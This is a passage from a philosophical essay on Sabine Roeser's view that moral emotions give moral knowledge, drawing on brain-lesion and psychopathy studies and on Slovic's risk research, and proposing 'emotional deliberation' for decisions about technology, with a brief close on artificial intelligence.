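She also cites the Iowa gambling task. In the original version, described in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara and colleagues, 1994), players received $2,000 in play money and drew 100 cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but carried penalties of $1,250 in every ten cards, a net loss of $250. The other two paid $50 a card with penalties of $250 in every ten, a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the second pair, while patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage kept going back to the first. The result suggests that emotion helps people avoid ruinous choices, but only the player's own interests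 were at stake, so it is evidence about prudence rather than morality.

Damasio's patient Elliot is a more relevant case. In the laboratory he could think of ways to handle a social problem and predict their consequences. He also reasoned at a fairly advanced level when interviewed about moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Yet he remarked after one such exercise that he still wouldn't know what to do, and outside the laboratory his decisions had wrecked his career and his marriages. One can say that Elliot knew what was right but could not decide or act on it. Mackenzie (2010), in *Emotions reflection and moral agency*, similarly summarises the research on these patients as showing intact reasoning but highly impaired decision-making.

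Roeser thinks Elliot lacked concrete moral knowledge. The stolen drug is a fairly concrete case, so she cannot mean that he was unable to judge any particular case. She could say that an interviewer describing a case has already selected the features that matter, whereas in life a person has to notice them. That seems to me the best defence of her reading, but the tests do not establish it.

A later study by Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, compared six ventromedial patients with twelve people who had other brain damage and twelve healthy people. The patients answered most questions normally, but they were more willing to approve a strongly aversive act that brought a greater benefit, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people in hiding. So they could judge particular cases, but their injury affected their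 judgements. Whether they had lost moral knowledge depends on whether the usual answer to those dilemmas is correct, and a utilitarian might say that the patients judged them more accurately than everyone else. Roeser thinks such findings show the limits of utilitarianism, but she needs a separate argument against utilitarianism to support that conclusion.

The location of the damage matters a good deal. Big Think reports on research by Jack van Honk and colleagues, who expected the basolateral nucleus of the amygdala to play a role in utilitarian judgment. They found the reverse of the ventromedial pattern in five people with damage there, who refused to sacrifice one person even to save thousands. The general statement that patients without emotions lose moral judgment omits this difference.

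Other evidence fits Roeser's view better. *Investigating emotion in moral cognition* (2007) reports that the ventromedial region is active when people merely look at pictures with moral content. Scientific American's *When Morality Is Hard to Like* presents the hypothesis that reason and emotion work together there to produce guilt, compassion and empathy. This is consistent with her view that moral emotions are both cognitive and felt, though activity in a brain region does not show that moral knowledge depends on that region.

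Her best support may come from people injured very young, whom Mackenzie describes as morally incompetent. In *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex*, Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two adults who had been injured before they were 16 months old. Unlike Elliot, both adults reasoned about moral dilemmas at an elementary level, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment. Perhaps people need emotions to acquire moral knowledge but can later keep much of it without them. However, the study covers only two people, and their injuries may have disrupted learning in other ways.

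### Psychopathy

Roeser also cites sociopaths, who often reason well but, she says, lack emotions and cannot make concrete moral judgments. In the classic experiment, reported in *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality*, Blair (1995) asked ten psychopaths and ten other inmates of secure hospitals about moral transgressions, such as hitting someone, and conventional ones, such as talking in class. Most people think that hitting would still be wrong if the rules allowed it, but that talking in class would not. The psychopaths did not draw this distinction. Surprisingly, they judged both kinds wrong whatever the rules allowed, and Blair suspected that they wanted to look reformed.

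Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, changed the task so that participants could not look good by condemning everything. Among 109 imprisoned offenders, the overall psychopathy score did not predict how well someone distinguished moral from conventional wrongs, although some components of it did. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*, found that psychopaths judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. If the title is right, psychopathy is mainly a failure of concern. Roeser can answer that someone may give the right verdict without understanding it, but then her claim is about moral understanding, as it was with Mary.

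Even a clear loss of judgment would not show that emotions *are* moral judgments, because emotion might only direct attention to the relevant facts while reason does the judging. In *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, Hutton argues against a related proposal by Jonna Vance and Preston Werner, who think that perceptual attention tends to be sensitive to morally relevant properties. He doubts that this sensitivity can explain moral knowledge. Someone can notice that one employee earns less without realising that this is unfair. Hutton thinks emotions can explain moral knowledge, but Ross would have attributed it to reason.

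### Telling correct emotions from mistaken ones

Hayenhjelm objects that even if emotions do give people moral beliefs, Roeser has no criterion for telling which of them are correct. Someone who mistakes a colour in bad light can usually find out by using the same capacity again in good light. But if one person sees an act as cruel and another sees it as just, they may differ because of their moral beliefs and past experiences, and it isn't clear what would correspond to looking again in good light. Roeser recommends using reason and other emotions, especially compassion, to check emotions. Hayenhjelm asks how anyone could know that compassion is the right check.

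Roeser answers that the moral truths themselves are the standard. She also distinguishes three capacities that moral knowledge requires. People need empirical knowledge to get the facts right, logical reasoning to make arguments consistent and find general patterns, and emotions to grasp what matters morally and help extend compassion from friends and family to strangers. Each capacity is fallible and needs a check suited to it. Nobody tests a proof by experiment, and she likewise sees no defect in needing emotional sensitivity to check moral understanding.

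This partly weakens the objection. Facts can show that someone is indignant about a pay gap that does not exist, and logic can reveal the inconsistency of someone who resents in others what he excuses in himself. Using emotions to check emotions is not unusual either, since people check memories against other memories. But the racist's contempt could pass both tests, so the problem of which emotions to trust remains. Pál-Wallin (2025), in *Affective Engagement*, would question the shared assumption that an emotion is correct when it represents something accurately. Roeser could not easily agree with him, because she connects emotions to objective moral truths through accurate representation.

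### "Necessary" and "paradigmatically"

Hayenhjelm took Roeser to hold that emotions are necessary for moral knowledge. Roeser answered that this was too strong as a general summary. She said she typically writes that emotions "paradigmatically" track moral truths, and that throughout the 2018 book she had argued "in terms of importance of emotions rather than necessity".

That is hard to reconcile with the book, where both part of a premise and the first of the three claims say that moral emotions are necessary for moral knowledge. In 2012 she also wrote that emotions are "necessary for making concrete moral judgments". In her 2020 replies, she says that moral perception needs emotions and that neither observation nor logic can replace emotional sensitivity. Yet she also allows for purely rational intuitions, and for abstract ethical reasoning without any emotion at the time.

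Two restrictions would make most of this consistent. Roeser could say that emotions are necessary only for understanding concrete situations, as she does in 2012 and in much of her reply to Hayenhjelm. She could also say that they need only have occurred in the past. Someone may now judge coolly that exploitation is wrong, but only because she, or the people who taught her, once felt indignation or compassion in particular cases. This would fit Roeser's use of Ross's intuitive induction, and the two patients injured in infancy would slightly support it. The claim would be interesting, but much weaker than the claim that a person must feel something whenever she knows that an act is wrong.

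### Reviews and endorsements of the 2011 book

At least two academic journals reviewed *Moral Emotions and Intuitions*. Niederbacher (2012) reviewed it in German in the *Zeitschrift für katholische Theologie*, a journal of Catholic theology, and Jessy Jordan reviewed it in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2013. Both reviews are four pages long. The open catalogue records don't include either reviewer's verdict. Kalf (2018), a Dutch review in *Boekbespreking*, covers Roeser's 2018 book instead.

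The easiest praise to find for Roeser's book is in the endorsements on the publisher's page. Robert C. Roberts, whose theory of emotions as construals Roeser draws on, calls affectual intuitionism "excitingly attractive" and recommends the book as a guide to the literature on intuitionism. Robert Audi, a prominent intuitionist, calls the theory novel and says that Roeser defends "provocative views" about emotions and moral knowledge. Neither endorsement discusses the argument that emotions are necessary.

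## From moral emotions to moral knowledge about risk

Roeser has mainly applied affectual intuitionism to risky technologies. She was publishing on emotions and risk by 2006, and brought this work together in her 2018 book, *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*. The book covers technologies such as nuclear energy and biotechnology, which can improve people's lives but can also harm them through accidents, pollution or misuse, and which often make people afraid or indignant. If, as her 2011 theory holds, a typical moral intuition is an emotion by which we judge a particular situation, then indignation about a chemical plant can be a moral intuition about that plant, and policy makers should not dismiss it merely for being an emotion.

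Her argument starts from psychological research on how ordinary people judge risks, much of it by Paul Slovic.

### How laypeople and experts rate risks

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic and his colleagues asked four groups how risky they considered 30 activities and technologies. Three groups were laypeople: members of the League of Women Voters, students, and members of the Active Club, a community service club. The fourth group were experts. Participants ranked the items by risk, gave the least risky one a 10, and rated the others in proportion, so an item that seemed twenty times as risky got 200.

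The lay groups agreed on many risks, for instance that handguns and motorcycles are very risky and vaccinations relatively safe. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, while the Active Club ranked it eighth. The experts judged nuclear power to be much less risky than the laypeople did, and surgery, swimming and X-rays to be riskier.

The researchers then found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' ratings followed these so closely that they apparently took "risk" to mean annual deaths. Lay ratings followed them only moderately. Fear of disaster explained much of the difference for nuclear power. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected it to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were a disastrous one, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. An official study had put the worst credible accident at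 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in the following year. (Prompt deaths exclude later deaths from cancer, so the figures are not strictly comparable.)

The potential for disaster explained little about how people rated the risks of most other items, so the researchers also had people rate each item on nine characteristics, such as how voluntary, controllable, familiar and dreaded its risks were. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. The researchers could predict the League's and students' risk ratings almost perfectly from dread, the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, and those groups' own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. The experts' ratings were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics.

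*Perceived risk* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein 1981) discusses biases in the judgments of both experts and laypeople. In a later passage that Roeser quotes in *Ethical intuitions about risks*, Slovic grants that laypeople sometimes lack information, but says that their conception of risk is "much richer than that of experts" and reflects legitimate concerns that experts usually omit. Roeser identifies these concerns with those philosophers of risk write about: justice, fairness, equity and autonomy.

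The 1979 study supports only part of that. Voluntariness is related to autonomy, but the researchers could predict lay ratings without it, and they did not ask whether people shared a technology's risks and benefits fairly. They also asked how risky each item was, which is a different question from whether its risks were acceptable. Someone who dreads nuclear power and expects 100,000 deaths from it may have no complaint about fairness.

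### The puzzle about lay judgments

Slovic's later work emphasised the part that feelings play in lay judgments. He interpreted it with dual process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, emotional system 1 and a slower, analytical system 2. On Roeser's reading, Slovic thinks that "risk as feeling", which belongs to system 1, can be a useful rule of thumb, but that the more reliable "risk as analysis" has to correct it. In *Uncertainty, risk and moral emotions*, an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, she objects that this brings back the technocratic approach that the earlier research had called into question. The puzzle comes from holding three claims together:

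1. Lay judgments about risk contain legitimate moral considerations that experts leave out.
2. Lay judgments about risk rest largely on emotions.
3. Emotions are unreliable, and analysis should correct them.

Anyone who accepts all three claims has little reason to expect moral insight from lay judgments in particular, although the claims are consistent, since an unreliable source is sometimes right. Roeser keeps the first two and rejects the third. One could instead argue that the legitimate part of a lay judgment does not come from emotion. For example, a woman may dread a nearby plant and also have calmly worked out that nobody asked her permission to build it. Evidence that laypeople are emotional and care about consent does not show that they notice the lack of consent through emotion, so Roeser needs her theory of moral emotions here.

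That theory also gives her a reason to reject the division into two systems. Her slides *Moral Emotions and Risky Technologies* give the example of guilt, which involves both a pang and the judgment that one has done something wrong. Guilt therefore has features of both systems, and she suggests that emotions belong to both or to neither, perhaps to a "system 3". In *Intuitions, emotions and gut reactions in decisions about risks* (2010), she made a similar argument against the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Joshua Greene, whose research seemed to show that people follow their gut feelings and find reasons afterwards. She replied that ethical intuitions and emotions can result from reflection and are not the same as spontaneous gut reactions.

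Roeser defends emotions as a guide to only some judgments about risk. In the paper on ethical intuitions, she distinguishes judgments about how large a risk is from judgments about whether it is morally acceptable. She agrees with the psychologists that intuition is a bad guide to a risk's size, but thinks it may be unavoidable and legitimate in judging moral acceptability. On this view, the third claim in the puzzle holds only for judgments about size.

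### Two technologies with equal expected deaths

An invented example shows how this is supposed to work. A company sells a heating stove to 100,000 people who live alone. It tells them that the stove has a 1 in 50,000 chance of killing its owner each year, and they buy it because it is cheap to run. Another company operates a chemical plant whose fumes expose 100,000 people downwind to the same annual chance of death. Nobody asked them, and the products and profits go to people elsewhere. For both technologies, the expected number of deaths a year is

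100,000 × 1/50,000 = 2.

If the total benefits are also equal, an analysis that only adds up deaths and benefits gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Most people would probably think the plant is worse. The totals don't show who bears the risk, who benefits or who agreed to it. An economist could add this information, say by giving extra weight to deaths among people who gain nothing, but would first have to decide that it matters, and how much, which arithmetic cannot settle. Roeser points out that formal models are far from value neutral. Counting all expected deaths alike is presumably one of the value choices they contain.

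Suppose a woman living downwind finds out how the company got its plant and becomes indignant. On Roeser's theory, her indignation is a felt judgment that the company is treating her and her neighbours unfairly. Through it she grasps that the missing consent matters morally, which she might not have grasped from reading the death figures. If the judgment is true and justified, she has moral knowledge about the risk.

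She cannot learn from her indignation that the chance of death is 1 in 50,000. If it were 1 in 5 million, the expected number of deaths would be one every fifty years, and she might be just as indignant. Roeser accepts this, and says that science and statistics must inform moral emotions about risk. She borrows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term "probability neglect" for the mistake of ignoring how likely a harm is. But she also describes a mistake she calls "complexity neglect", which people make when they decide about risks without moral emotions.

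Judging the plant requires all three capacities that Roeser thinks moral knowledge needs. Empirical research establishes the probabilities, who lives downwind, and whether anyone consulted them. Logic shows whether the woman is consistent, for instance whether she would also object to a plant that employed her and exposed somebody else. Emotion lets her grasp what the risk means for the people who bear it. Someone still has to weigh the results. Roeser, like Ross, would rely on a judgment about the whole case to decide whether the plant would still be worse if it caused one expected death a year and the stove caused two.

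It's less clear that the woman needed to be indignant. A reader of the description above can notice that consent is missing while feeling hardly anything, and Roeser says that ethical theories can support the values that emotions about risk reveal. As with Mary and the tomatoes, indignation may help the woman understand the unfairness better without being the only way to discover it.

The example also works better with indignation than with fear. In her 2012 chapter, Roeser includes fear, along with sympathy and compassion, among the emotions that help people grasp fairness, justice, equity and autonomy. But if the plant were harmless and the company had merely bullied the town into accepting it, fear of the plant would not fit. Steinert and Roeser distinguish substantive values, which concern a technology and its effects, from procedural values, which concern how people make decisions about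 it. A frightened resident may really be objecting to the procedure, but her fear would then be a symptom of her concern about fairness, not a perception of unfairness. This matters because the emotion that helped predict the lay ratings in 1979 was dread.

### Emotional deliberation

Someone has to ask a frightened resident to find out whether she is worried about the fumes or about the procedure. Roeser wants public decisions to include such conversations, a proposal she calls emotional deliberation and developed partly with Udo Pesch. She contrasts it with two approaches she considers mistaken, technocracy and populism, neither of which examines the values behind the public's emotions. A technocratic authority ignores those emotions and decides by quantitative methods alone. A populist authority treats them as the end of the discussion, or exploits them to win support for what it wants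 to do. Existing forms of public participation sometimes discuss values, but they usually make no explicit room for emotions.

In the invented town, a technocratic authority might approve the plant because two deaths a year is below some limit, and a populist one might close it because voters are angry. Under Roeser's proposal, the residents would explain what makes them angry, the engineers would explain the emissions, and both would consider whether the remedy is a filter, compensation, a different site or no plant. In her slides, Roeser suggests that experts and laypeople could write scenarios for acceptable technologies together. She also mentions an interactive dashboard for energy policy. Roeser and Steinert (2023) describe it in *Emotions, Risk, and Responsibility* as a way for members of the public to try different energy mixes and see the effects on different people. She cites the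 Dutch government's 2014 risk policy as an example of one that takes emotions and values into account.

Roeser and Steinert would extend the approach to companies. An engineer may feel uncomfortable about a cost-cutting design choice because it makes the product less safe, and a firm that lets her say so may discover the problem earlier. Roeser and Steinert also think emotions can help when values conflict, since strong feelings indicate how much people care about something and compassion helps each side understand the other. They hope this will overcome stalemates and lead to more acceptable technologies, but they offer a research agenda and no trials. They say there has been almost no research on how to build emotions into innovation systematically.

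Roeser and Steinert call emotions "gateways to values". This could mean that residents' anger about a plant reveals what they value, or that it reveals that the plant is actually unfair. A company that wanted only to avoid protests would be interested in what the residents value, but Roeser's moral realism requires that emotions can also reveal actual unfairness. She and Steinert acknowledge this difference when they say that uncovering people's values is not enough, because some emotions and values are morally indefensible. For example, someone may oppose a technology out of prejudice against the organisation introducing it. Roeser and Steinert propose more open-minded deliberation as a remedy.

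Madeleine Hayenhjelm noticed a similar shift in the 2018 book. Moral emotions seem to be direct perceptions of moral truth in Roeser's theory, but in the chapters on policy they become pointers to values that need further scrutiny. If a resident's anger is a perception, it already gives the authorities some reason to believe that the plant is unfair, whereas a pointer gives them a reason to investigate. Roeser answers that her claims were modest throughout, because a fallible perception needs scrutiny too. That removes the inconsistency, but emotional deliberation seems to need emotions only as pointers.

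### Risks that nobody can see

Hayenhjelm also doubts that the theory suits risks. She finds it convincing for cases such as a baby left outdoors in the baking sun, where an observer can see nearly everything that matters. With risks, however, the harm has not happened yet. The victims may be strangers or, as with climate change, people not yet born, and the threat may be invisible, as with air pollution. People's emotions about such a risk are therefore responses to a description of it, and its writer has already chosen what to emphasize.

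Roeser replies that people also have emotions about distant and complicated situations, and should have them when they deliberate. She accepts that emotions are not equally reliable in concrete and abstract cases, but says that someone who thinks about a risk abstractly may not appreciate its impact on people. Complicated cases make both reasoning and emotion more fallible. She adds that feeling torn between two options can be a sign that a dilemma is real.

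People do get indignant about things they have only read about, but their feelings may depend on how those things are described. This is harder for Roeser to answer, because she holds that emotions pick out what matters in a situation. Someone who learns about an industrial plant from a table of deaths will probably feel quite differently from someone who learns about the same plant from a film about one family. To decide which response to trust, we have to ask what each description left out. Roeser's advice to consult several stakeholders helps, since they are unlikely to describe the plant in the same way, but it relies on comparing descriptions as much as on feeling.

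### Whether one good expert would be enough

Even if decisions about risk need moral emotions, they may not need laypeople. Hayenhjelm points out that a single competent person with the right emotions and good reasoning could supply the moral input, and nothing prevents experts from taking a broader view than they usually do. She thinks there are better arguments for including the public. One is that a decision is democratically legitimate only if the people it affects have a part in it. Another comes from contractualism, the theory that what is right depends on what those people could agree to.

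Roeser concedes that in theory one person could grasp the moral truths, but says that in practice everyone misses things, and people in different positions notice different things. Experts who depend on quantitative methods are especially likely to overlook something. She also accepts the democratic arguments, but concentrates on what laypeople know because others usually neglect it.

This is a good practical argument for asking the people downwind, but it depends on how narrow the experts are. A panel that was varied and sensitive enough might learn all that the residents could tell it, perhaps by interviewing them, and then decide without them. The residents could still complain that nobody had asked for their consent. Even an ideal expert who knew that their consent was needed could not give it for them. In cases like the plant, then, the democratic argument explains the residents' complaint,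 which Roeser's argument about knowledge cannot do.

### Misleading emotions and how to cultivate them

Steffen Steinert worries that emotions often make public life worse. Collective anger and fear have fuelled hatred and exclusion, and the psychologist Paul Bloom has argued that even empathy can motivate cruelty. Steinert thinks that emotions help only in the right setting, and complains that Roeser says little in her 2018 book about how to create one. Her ten suggestions for discussing risk, which include talking openly about emotions and treating laypeople and experts symmetrically, may improve a single meeting without making anybody more sensitive in the long run. He also doubts her claim that art about technology can help, because he found no empirical study showing that art makes people more compassionate. His own ideas include evening classes, school lessons and virtual reality. In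 one Stanford project, participants experienced becoming homeless in virtual reality, and the researchers reported a lasting increase in empathy.

Roeser agrees that art can mislead and manipulate, and says that people need to encounter different perspectives and reflect on their own responses to a work. They can also use one emotion to examine another, as when someone feels ashamed of her contempt. For the longer term, she looks to education, which she compares with Aristotle's idea that people acquire good character by habit. She thinks students of engineering, medicine or economics should learn to reflect morally and emotionally as part of those subjects, not only in a separate course.

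A school that tried to cultivate moral emotions would have to decide which ones to encourage. Compassion for people downwind of a hazard seems an easy choice, but teachers in a racist society might cultivate contempt just as carefully. As Hayenhjelm complained, Roeser's theory has no independent criterion for telling correct emotions from mistaken ones, so the curriculum would depend on its designers' moral judgment. All moral education depends on such judgment, and that is no reason to give up on it, but it does mean that cultivation can't be what makes emotions trustworthy.

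### Artificial intelligence

Roeser has applied the same view to artificial intelligence. In the abstract of her October 2021 talk *Moral Emotions and the Promises and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, she grants that emotions can cloud people's understanding of quantitative information, but argues that they help people assess justice, dignity, responsibility and autonomy. She says that human emotions "presumably by definition outperform artificial intelligence" in ethical sensitivity and imagination, because these capacities are embodied and embedded. If that is true by definition, it does not tell us whether a machine's moral verdicts would be any worse. She concludes that people should draw on their emotions when deliberating about which tasks to delegate to machines and which to keep. In their 2023 chapter, Roeser and Steinert add that social media companies use AI to push emotional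 content, which tends to encourage poorly considered emotions over reflective ones such as compassion. They think companies could redesign the platforms to support emotional deliberation, for example by giving users feedback while they type a message that might hurt someone.
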